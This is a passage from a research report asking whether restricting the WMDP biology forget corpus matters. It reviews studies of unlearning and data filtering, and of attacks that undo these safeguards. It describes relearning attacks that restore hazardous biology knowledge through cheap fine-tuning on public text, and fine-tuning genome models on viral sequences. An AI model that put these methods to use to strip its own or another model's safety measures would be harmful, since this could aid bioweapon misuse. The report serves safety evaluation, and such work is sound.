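If the five premises are independent and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 3%. But $p$ is much smaller, because there must also be an attacker who wants to fine-tune a model for this purpose, would succeed with the corpus, and would fail without it. If $H$ is a pandemic that kills millions of people, even a very small $p$ could justify making researchers fill in a form and wait a day.

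Restricting one compiled copy of the literature does far less harm than restricting the literature itself, because doctors and biologists can still read the original papers. Restricting the literature would slow down medicine and public health, including the work that protects people from pandemics. This difference in $C$ is needed to answer the objection that the reasoning for restricting the corpus could justify restricting almost anything about viruses, since nobody can prove that a given textbook or review article will never contribute to a pandemic.

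## Using a forget corpus to restore unlearned knowledge

An attacker might use a forget corpus either to restore knowledge a model has unlearned or to teach it new knowledge. In the first case, which researchers call relearning, the model learned the subject in pre-training, a developer removed that knowledge through unlearning, and further training brings it back.

### Why a little text can be enough

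A model that has stopped giving the right answers may still contain them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure by asking what would happen if a fact had been different. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that the year had been 1949, and that a developer trained the same model on text with that date and then ran the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure really erases the date, the final weights should not depend on which year was correct, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

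$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights after the original training, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is above zero, someone who holds the weights could in principle do better than guessing.

RMU probably falls well short of this standard. Li and colleagues concede that because it changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They found almost nothing with probes, but probes test a model's activations and can miss information stored in the weights.

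A small experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, shows that training a model on text that doesn't contain suppressed knowledge can restore that knowledge. They trained a model to memorise lists of common names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that it never saw "Mark" in that position. The model began to produce "Mark" again because unlearning had made both names improbable but left the association between them intact. When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, it came back in every test after the longest retraining. With three repetitions it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

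Something similar may happen with biology. Sondej and colleagues, who developed RepSelect, examined the directions in which a model's activations vary most on hazardous text. In the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, these directions mostly represent common English words and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", which harmless text also uses. The specialist details lie in many weaker directions. RMU and the other standard methods concentrate their changes in the strong, shared directions, and so does an attacker's fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, an attacker mainly needs text that gets the model processing the subject normally again, even if that text doesn't contain the missing facts.

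### The relearning test in the WMDP paper

Li and colleagues ran their relearning test with the cybersecurity forget corpus, which was public. They applied unlearning to Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on the corpus until the loss levelled off. The model regained its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. They used Mistral because Zephyr, the chat model built from it, had been difficult to fine-tune on raw documents. The results come from the project's first release, so the unlearning method was presumably CUT, the predecessor of RMU.

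Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. They designed it for closed models and placed relearning outside their threat model (the set of attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand). The provider can make the last change to a closed model, but not to one whose weights an attacker can modify. They encouraged others to work on this problem.

The test shows that a forget corpus is enough to undo unlearning, but not that one is needed, because Li and colleagues describe no comparison with other text. Some of the recovery may have been ordinary learning, since the corpus could contain the answers to some of the questions.

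### Restoring biology with other text

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method used up to 1,600 short passages from the restricted forget corpus. The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the unlearned versions answered between 24% and 32%. The team then attacked each version in several ways, including fine-tuning. After the most effective attack on each version's weights or activations, seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%. The RMU version's score rose from 26% to 57%, which put it about 70% as far above chance as the original model.

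The exception was TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, which reached only 36%. But TAR had badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, so the model was of little use to an attacker.

The same kinds of attack raised the original model's score by only one point, to 71%. This suggests that the attacks taught the model very little biology and mostly recovered what it already knew.

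The fine-tuning attacks used passages from the forget corpus, the biology retain corpus or Wikitext. Each attack used at most a few hundred short passages, about as much text as 30 research papers, or roughly a thousandth of the forget corpus. A single weight update on a few dozen passages from the retain corpus raised the scores of six of the eight versions by more than 25 points. The retain corpus is public and was meant to leave out the topics of the questions.

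This doesn't prove that retain text works as well as forget text, but it shows that restricting the forget corpus leaves an effective substitute in public. Wikitext seems to work differently. The models on which training on Wikitext succeeded were more like those on which some prompt-based attacks succeeded than those on which training on biology papers did. One possible reason is that Che and colleagues had used Wikitext as the retain text during unlearning, so the models already processed it normally and further training on it would do little to change them.

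Hu and colleagues used text further removed from the official corpora. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. A filter removed anything that answered a test question. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on this text and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B had averaged 5.9 before unlearning. Five unlearning methods lowered this to between 1.1 and 2.2, and relearning raised it to between 5.0 and 6.2. Llama-3-8B started lower, at 3.7, but showed the same pattern.

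These grades are rough because the grader rewarded relevant, well-written answers and could not test them in a laboratory or on a computer network. One relearned model got 6 out of 10 on a cybersecurity question for an answer that was mainly a general essay about smart homes. The relearned models sometimes scored higher than the originals, more likely because their style had changed than because they had gained expertise.

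To find out how closely the text has to match the subject, Hu and colleagues also tried different kinds of text on a model unlearned by gradient ascent:

| Text used for relearning | Score on WMDP questions |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General background in German | 43.8% |
| General background in English | 47.8% |

Because the questions are in English, the German result suggests that the subject of the text matters much more than its wording. Training on gibberish had no effect, so the model doesn't recover from just any training.

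Other work suggests that the subject of the fine-tuning text may not always matter. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), one team restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capability by fine-tuning it on only ten unrelated examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also warns that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo unlearning. These findings are compatible with the gibberish result. Ordinary sentences exercise much more of a model than gibberish does, and RMU's changes to three layers may be easier to disturb than gradient ascent's changes to the whole model.

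A recovered test score can also overstate how much usable knowledge a model has regained. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr on their background text, its multiple-choice score rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, not far below the original 51.8%. Its written answers hardly improved, from 1.9 to 2.2 out of 10, and most of them only repeated the same token. A modified attack that targeted the layers RMU had changed raised the written score to 4.8, but the multiple-choice score fell to 40.3%. Li and colleagues and Che and colleagues measured recovery on multiple-choice questions, so some of their recovered models may have been less useful than the scores suggest.

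### Training on independent facts

A common weakness of relearning experiments is that the relearning text may overlap with the test, so a higher score may reflect what the model learned from that text rather than what it retained after unlearning. Hu and colleagues tested for this using a benchmark about ten invented authors. They had a model unlearn all ten, retrained it on material that mentioned only one book by each, and asked it for the titles of the others. The model named one of these titles in up to 40% of attempts. A model trained only on the relearning material never named one, so the titles must have survived in the unlearned model's weights.

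Deeb and Roger built their whole method around this problem. They start with a set of facts that are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They unlearn the whole set, then divide it into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and answers questions about $V$. Since $T$ contains no information about $V$, correct answers have to come from the weights. They compare the result with the original model after the same training:

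$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

They applied this test mainly to Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts that the model had learned in pre-training. These were the years of historical events, questions from MMLU split so that $T$ and $V$ never shared a subject, and a version of WMDP without questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions. For each set, the attacker trained on 628 questions and answered 157 others. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also uses retain text, and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the rest of the model.

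This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because the accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which would restore roughly four fifths of the original margin above chance. Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU version of Zephyr that the WMDP team released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

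The WMDP result may be the most important one here for someone trying to undo unlearning. The attacker trained the model on other WMDP questions, all of which are public, and did not use the restricted corpus. The experts who screened the questions probably didn't consider that a few hundred harmless ones could restore a model's ability to answer the others.

In a blog post about the results, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger concludes that current unlearning is much closer to refusal training than to removing information. One reader objected that the test might be too strict, because perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap that lets the model work out the missing knowledge after a little fine-tuning. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can recover the knowledge so easily, an attacker can probably do it too. This seems right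 for misuse, where it makes no practical difference whether the model remembers a fact or reconstructs it.

Unlearning worked better on facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented random names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but remained high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. They tried only one such set of facts, but the result is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that insert knowledge before removing it.

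### Unlearning that resists relearning

Several newer methods try to make unlearning harder to undo. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, start from the idea that ordinary unlearning switches off harmful parts of a model before it has finished erasing them, after which the training procedure can no longer find them. MUDMAN therefore trains a copy of the model to recover the knowledge, as an attacker would, and uses the copy to identify what still needs to be removed. It then changes a weight only if the change would not harm the model's performance on retain text.

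The team reports that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%. For biology, they unlearned and relearned with Pile-Bio, a collection of molecular biology texts from a public dataset, instead of the official forget corpus, and measured the outcome with the WMDP questions. Their models were small, with at most about one billion parameters, and they simplified TAR for the comparison. They acknowledge that they didn't run Deeb and Roger's test, so MUDMAN might make knowledge harder to recover without erasing it.

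Some of the same researchers introduced RepSelect a year later. It leaves the strong, shared directions mostly alone and changes the weaker ones that are specific to the hazardous subject. Only about 6% of its changes fall in the 50 strongest directions, compared with 33% to 41% for competing methods. An attacker's fine-tuning tends to act on the strong directions, so it tends not to undo RepSelect's changes.

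To test whether unlearned knowledge could be restored, Sondej and colleagues trained the unlearned models on 282 paraphrased facts from the WMDP biology questions, then measured the probability the models gave to the answers to 95 other questions. They did the same for cybersecurity with slightly larger sets. Even after this attack, the unlearning method RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method, across three models and five subjects or behaviours. Knowing how RepSelect worked did not make the attack more effective.

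The ratio makes the difference look larger than it may be in practice. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's behaviour on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. On biology with Llama, the older methods had barely unlearned anything by then, so even a small improvement over them can produce a large ratio. The limit is fair, since developers don't want to ruin their models, but it kept the older methods from being tested at full strength. The attack was also fairly small. It trained on a few hundred short facts, which is a good test of whether hidden knowledge comes back easily, but an attacker with the official corpus could train on thousands of full papers.

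Two other papers from 2026 report progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* presents a method called MCU, and models unlearned with it score lower on the WMDP cybersecurity questions after an attack. *Not All Change Is Damage* adds a technique called UMU to existing methods, including RMU. On WMDP, this reduced recovery in a three-billion-parameter model, whether the training used examples of the unlearned knowledge or ordinary instructions on other subjects. Protection against ordinary instructions is valuable because people who train a model for other purposes may undo the unlearning by accident.

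### What the restricted corpus adds

The restricted biology corpus gives an attacker very little extra help in reversing the most common unlearning methods. An attacker can already use the public retain corpus, the public WMDP questions or general articles about the same subjects, and each has restored most of the score lost to unlearning in at least one experiment. A person could gather enough text in an afternoon. Relearning is also useful to an attacker only when a developer releases the unlearned model and keeps the original private, and the originals in these experiments were public too.

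The forget corpus might still produce a fuller recovery. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the RMU version of Llama remained 13 points below the original after the best attack, and more text on exactly the unlearned subjects might have closed some of that gap. The corpus might also help restore written answers, which are harder to recover than multiple-choice scores. But more training isn't always better. In the experiment with invented authors, the model eventually began to imitate its relearning material and named fewer of the missing books.

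The forget corpus could become more valuable to attackers as unlearning improves. If a method such as RepSelect leaves too little knowledge in the weights for training on a few hundred facts to restore the rest, the attacker has to supply what is missing, and general biology papers or harmless questions may no longer be enough. Restoring the knowledge would then be much like teaching it for the first time, so the content of the corpus would matter far more. For now, a better unlearning method would protect an unlearned open-weight model more than withholding the forget corpus would.

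## Using a forget corpus to teach a model new knowledge

Teaching a model new knowledge is harder for an attacker than restoring suppressed knowledge. A model that never saw a subject in training has none to restore, so the fine-tuning text has to supply the facts. Trying to teach such a model is also the closest test of the concern that led to restricting the biology corpus.

To run the test, researchers need a model that doesn't know the subject but is otherwise competent. Unlearning doesn't reliably produce one, as the relearning experiments showed. Data filtering comes much closer, because a model can't learn from text that its developer removed before training. But the experiment is expensive, because researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on data that includes the subject and one on data that doesn't.

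### Training models without hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that mixed more web text with academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of questions and instructions. They filtered hazardous biology out of the data for every model except the baseline. A $476,000 computing contract covered the training runs.

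The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from the list the team extracted from the forget corpus. In the first stage, it removed 8.4% of the web documents, or about 35 million. The weak filter worked the same way in the first stage, but in the second it passed flagged documents to a classifier, a small model that decided whether each one was about the hazardous subject. It removed 5% of the second-stage documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter. The team repeated a little of the remaining text when training models on filtered data, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

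| Test, before any fine-tuning | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, harder to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer options alone. For the third row, the researchers don't show the model the options together. They compute the probability it assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice.

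The filtered models were guessing on the last measure, where chance is 25%. On the second, they kept half or slightly more of the baseline's margin above chance, which could be leftover knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain their gap with the baseline, because the baseline and the weakly filtered model both improved by about two points when O'Brien and colleagues gave them nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice documents. So it is roughly, but not exactly, true that the filtered models had never learned the subject.

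The baseline also had limited knowledge of biology. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions and used the rest of the budget for filtering experiments. Zephyr-7B, which is about the same size, scored 63.7% before unlearning. Even if an attacker had fully recovered the baseline's performance, the resulting model would have known less of this biology than the original Zephyr-7B, which was already free to download.

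### Fine-tuning on the forget corpus

The team then fine-tuned the models on the official biology forget corpus for up to 10,000 steps. The full run made two passes through all the papers, or 305 million tokens. The team attacked each model four times and averaged the results.

O'Brien and colleagues published the outcome as curves, without a table of final scores. In a blog post about the study, they write that every model's WMDP score improved, but the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the baseline. Two complete passes through the corpus therefore raised the filtered models' scores, and may have taught them something, but did not make up for what filtering had removed.

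Later work sometimes describes this result as a full recovery. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 305 million tokens as the amount needed to regain the lost performance, and estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Their cost estimate is still useful as the price of an attempt. They estimate that the computing for one fine-tuning run would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. That cost would deter almost nobody, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good text is scarcer than computing.

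For comparison with the filtered models, the team also applied circuit breaking to the baseline model. This unlearning method scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. A small amount of fine-tuning on the forget corpus returned the circuit-broken model to its original level. Fine-tuning on Wikitext, which has little to do with hazardous biology, also undid the circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. If the filtered models had only suppressed the knowledge, the Wikitext training should have recovered some of it, as it did for the circuit-broken model.

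O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper-resistance and distinguish it from robustness. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good text, and hope only that it will be enough against people who have little such text. An attacker with the whole forget corpus has plenty, so the experiment is a fairly severe test of filtering by that standard.

One possible reason the corpus didn't do more is its size. The strong filter removed 35 million documents in the first stage, or roughly 42 billion tokens if they were of average length for the web documents. A single pass through the forget corpus is 152 million tokens, less than half a percent of that. Most of the removed text was probably harmless, but it would also have included lectures, news articles and encyclopedia entries that explain the same facts in many different ways. A research paper usually states its findings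 once or twice and assumes that readers know the rest.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the forget corpus, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one heavily altered, with constant references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these into the last stage of training, expecting false beliefs to make the model harder to teach. Instead, the false documents often raised its WMDP scores. They suspect that any biology-like text tunes a model to the subject and helps it exploit patterns in the questions. The subtler rewrites may also have left many true statements intact.

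In another attack, they searched for a change to the models' activations that produced correct answers on 32 practice questions, then applied it to the rest of the test. This added no text about biology, but it was surprisingly effective when the model could see all four options, though not when the team scored each answer separately. Some of the rise after fine-tuning on the real papers may likewise come from better test-taking, so the curves probably overstate how much the models learned from the corpus.

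### A filter built from the same papers

In this experiment, the forget corpus supplied the filter's terms, many of the classifier's training examples, and the fine-tuning text. The WMDP questions came from the same body of papers. This overlap makes the result harder to apply to other models.

The experiment favored the attack in one respect, because the fine-tuning text matched almost exactly what the filter had removed and what the test covered. A real attacker would seldom have such text, since developers who filter their training data don't normally publish samples of what they removed. If the best-matched text available left a gap, less suitable text should leave a larger one. Seen this way, the experiment is strong evidence that filtering is hard to reverse.

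But the overlap may also have made the models unusually slow to learn. The filter removed documents that shared vocabulary with the corpus, and much of that vocabulary is standard in virology and immunology. The filtered models therefore lost much background knowledge along with the hazardous facts, and were then trained on specialist papers without it. A model filtered more precisely would keep that background and might learn more from the same papers.

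O'Brien and colleagues released a model that could test this. They trained it with a much narrower filter, which removed under 1% of the first-stage documents, but did not include it among the 11 models in their main experiments. If fine-tuning brought it up to the baseline much faster than the others, overfiltering would explain much of the other models' resistance. The effects of more precise filters might then be easier to reverse, which would be a problem for developers, who want to remove as little harmless text as possible.

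The team fine-tuned on the forget corpus and on Wikitext, but not on the public retain corpus or on other papers from PubMed. The results show that the biology papers in the forget corpus raise the scores of filtered models and that general encyclopedia text doesn't, but they don't show whether other biology papers would raise them too.

### Putting the papers in the prompt

The team also used its 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget corpus to test how well the filtered models could use text in the prompt. The models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the baseline when the prompt included the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best results may need knowledge from both the weights and the prompt.

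Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, because it disrupts a model whenever it processes hazardous text, including text in the prompt. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the team fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, every combination of defences failed. The fine-tuning probably didn't have to teach the models much, because the abstracts supplied the facts. It only had to disable the circuit breaking, which fine-tuning on Wikitext can also do.

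If a model can use the papers without any training, an attacker might not need to teach it. The team replies that such an attacker could use the search tool directly. That is convincing for this test, almost by design, because the team wanted questions that would be trivial for anyone with the right abstract, and someone who already has it has little use for a model that repeats it.

The reply is weaker for a person who doesn't know which paper to read or can't follow it. The test assumed perfect retrieval, with only the one relevant abstract in each prompt. In practice a search tool returns many papers, some irrelevant or contradictory, and a model that could sort through them and explain the result would be a real help to its user. The forget corpus could supply the papers for such a tool, but so could PubMed, which is far larger and already has a search engine. The restriction therefore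 does little to prevent this use.

### How much text teaching takes

Several later studies measured how much fine-tuning text a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. None of them used the WMDP corpus, and they measured text prediction instead of answers to questions. The quantity they report is

$$N^{*} = \min\{N : \ell(\theta_N) \le \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}})\}$$

where $\theta_N$ stands for the weights of the filtered model after fine-tuning on $N$ tokens, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the weights of an unfiltered model of the same size, and $\ell$ for the average next-token loss on text about the missing subject that neither training nor fine-tuning included. A larger $N^{*}$ means that the subject is harder to teach.

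Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this for a small, 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They mainly studied knowledge localization, which is meant to confine a subject to one part of the model instead of filtering it out of the training data. The developer reserves some of the model's components for the subject, in this case biology. During training, text that a classifier labels as biology can change only those components, and the developer sets them to zero after training. The method is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes, because biology articles that the classifier misses still tend to change mainly the reserved components.

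The localized model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, or about 350 training steps, to match the unfiltered model. A model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million, and one that was also not trained on medicine, chemistry and earth science needed 92 million. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. Teaching the subject therefore took about seven times as much text as relearning it after RMU, and removing the components that held the subject worked about as well as never training on it.

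Other measurements were far lower. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared ordinary filtering, which removes whole documents, with removing only the medical words and phrases. Filtering whole documents made their largest models only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing only the words and phrases made them only as good as one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

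These losses were much easier to reverse than to produce. When fine-tuned on PubMed text, the largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as an RMU model to catch up, while the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding that filtering biohazard text made a model more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as post-training methods did. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents, which had only a small advantage on Rathi and Radford's measure.

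In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with gradient ascent. While training on the filtered text, they regularly applied gradient ascent to the most medical of the removed documents, so that the model learned to predict them badly. These documents in effect served as a forget corpus throughout pre-training rather than after it. Like Rathi and Radford, they counted the PubMed tokens an attacker would need to fine-tune the model to match an unfiltered one, and they gave the attacker whichever fine-tuning settings worked fastest.

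In a model with about one billion parameters, the attack undid filtering alone after 0.10 million tokens, the equivalent of about 16 papers from the WMDP corpus. With suppression added, it took 2.09 million tokens, or about 340 papers. That is about twenty times as much text, but Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that both amounts are small. The larger is 0.01% of the model's original training text.

A model's apparent ignorance before fine-tuning poorly predicted how hard it was to teach. The team also applied RMU to the filtered billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, this model was worse at predicting the answers to medical questions than the suppressed model, but it caught up on PubMed text after 0.15 million tokens, about a fourteenth of what the suppressed model needed. A developer who tests the finished model without fine-tuning it could easily pick the weaker safeguard.

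| Safeguard | Model size (parameters) | Missing subject | Fine-tuning text (tokens) | Compared with unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | 305 million | Test scores still lower |
| Filtering, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85–92 million | Same loss |
| Localization, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million | Same loss |
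| Filtering, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | Same loss |
| Filtering and suppression, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million | Same loss |

The results for filtering alone range from 0.10 million tokens to more than 305 million, a factor of over 3,000. Differences in subject and model size can hardly account for all of that, and the choice of measure probably matters more. Next-token loss averages over every word in a paper, and most of those words don't state facts. A model can lower its loss on PubMed text with very little training by learning the style, layout and common vocabulary of research articles, but to answer a question about a particular virus, it has to have learned the relevant fact.

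The choice of test text may explain why Shilov and colleagues got such a large number with the same measure. Their unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and the test used the same kind of text, so an attacker had to match a model already trained on both the style and the subject. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, but the test used PubMed papers. Fine-tuning on a few papers would have given the attacker's model an advantage in style, which could make up for a lack of medical knowledge.

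Their tests on medical questions fit this explanation. They continued the attack on the billion-parameter model to about 16 million tokens, well beyond the point where it matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. The model with suppression was still worse at predicting correct answers than the one with filtering alone, so matching the loss had not erased the differences in what the models knew.

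O'Brien and colleagues' result therefore deserves more weight than the small numbers as evidence about the WMDP corpus, because they used the actual corpus, a larger model and a test of specific knowledge. However, they tried only a few versions of the attack and expect that better ones exist. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, searched harder for the attacker's best settings, which may explain part of the difference.

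The experiments also leave open whether larger models are easier to teach. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, as the models grew from 113 million to about a billion parameters, the text needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens to 0.10 million. With suppression, it rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. These models are all much smaller than the best open-weight models of 2026, which might learn much more from reading a paper once.

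### Teaching genome and protein models

Some models train on biological sequences instead of prose. A genome model predicts the next letter in a strand of DNA, and a protein model predicts missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Their developers also filter hazardous data. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The omitted sequences are the counterpart of a forget corpus, and public databases hold many of them.

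Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences. They withheld one virus species and trained the model on its close relatives. Within an hour of training on a single GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models), the model predicted the withheld species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. The training helped much less with more distantly related viruses. When they withheld a whole genus (a group of related species), the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence, fell by about 20% in one experiment and did not fall significantly in the other.

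They also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. About 29 GPU-hours of fine-tuning raised this to 0.164, close to the level of a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

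Evo 2 may already have had some knowledge of viruses before fine-tuning. Wei, Che and colleagues trained simple probes on its internal activations, without changing the model, and the probes predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered protein model did. Some of the probes' knowledge came from the several thousand measured mutations they were trained on. But the activations must have contained something useful, perhaps because viral genes follow many of the same rules as other genes. There was no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare with, so it isn't clear how much ability the model lost through filtering or how much of it the fine-tuning restored.

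Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for protein models by training versions of ESM-2, a widely used design, on data with and without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but had almost no effect on predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral mutations by 0.124.

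Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model, and performance on other proteins fell only slightly. Larger models needed more data to recover because filtering had lowered their performance more. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for these models.

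Their results are more encouraging about controlling data. The models needed sequences from a given viral family, not just from other families, to predict that family well. This broadly agrees with the weak transfer between genera that Wei, Che and colleagues found. Restricting sequences could therefore help if the restriction covered whole groups of related viruses, since leaving close relatives available would largely defeat it. However, most of the relevant sequences are already public, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate.

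The sequence experiments are weaker evidence about a corpus of research papers than their similar design suggests. A protein model is trained and tested on sequences, so each new example is direct practice for the task. A language model trained on papers has to extract facts from long passages and then use them to answer questions in a different form. That extra step may be why fine-tuning restored nearly all capability in the protein models, while two passes through the WMDP papers left O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models below a fairly weak baseline.

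## From higher test scores to hazardous competence

Fine-tuning on the forget corpus raised the WMDP scores of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, but a higher score only means that a model picks the right option more often. An attacker would have to ask open-ended questions, understand the answers, and get further with them than with a search engine or another model. A model can improve on the test without becoming more useful to an attacker.

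To find out whether a higher score reflects usable knowledge, researchers can ask questions without options and have experts grade the written answers. Finding out whether better answers help anyone takes an experiment with people. Some attempt a realistic task with the model, similar people attempt it without, and judges compare the results. The difference is the marginal uplift:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{new resource}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{best alternative})$$

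An attacker with a forget corpus could fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Without the corpus, the attacker's best alternative would be a good open-weight model and a web browser. Comparing the fine-tuned model with no AI at all, rather than with that alternative, would make the corpus look far more dangerous than it is.

### What a WMDP score measures

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. This probably works because question writers add qualifications to the correct answer to make it strictly correct. The score is five or six points higher than those of the team's two main filtered models and only seven points lower than that of their unfiltered one. A filtered model could therefore gain about five points during fine-tuning just by learning to prefer long answers.

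The answer options contain clues to the correct answer besides their length. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. At least the best of them hadn't simply memorised the test, because that model's reported training data ended in December 2023 and WMDP came out the following March.

Every model the team tested did worse on the two stricter versions, which leave out the 405 questions that all three models had guessed or score each answer separately:

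| Model | All questions | Harder to guess | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 53% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67% | 58% | 43% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 65% | 46% |

The choice of version also affects how the models compare. Gemma beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full test but only ties with it when the options are hidden. Since that gap depends on the test format, a fine-tuned model could also gain eight points for reasons that depend on the format.

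The stricter versions also have problems. Scoring answers separately penalises a model that knows a fact but would word it differently. Leaving out the guessable questions also removes some that test real knowledge, because a model can sometimes reject an option by knowing that the statement is false. The team's figures suggest that this happens often. On the 405 guessable questions, the unfiltered model beat the filtered ones by 17 and 24 points, compared with about 9 on the rest. If answering these questions took only test-taking tricks, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to the scores.

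So WMDP measures knowledge of biology, but not precisely. A 20-point rise after fine-tuning would be hard to explain without some learning, while a five-point rise could easily be an artefact.

### The 122 withheld questions

Zephyr-7B did about as well on the 122 withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues infer from this that WMDP scores track more dangerous knowledge. Elsewhere they go further and cite the same test as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use.

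The test can't support the stronger claim, because it measured only multiple-choice answers. Its support for the weaker claim is also limited. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

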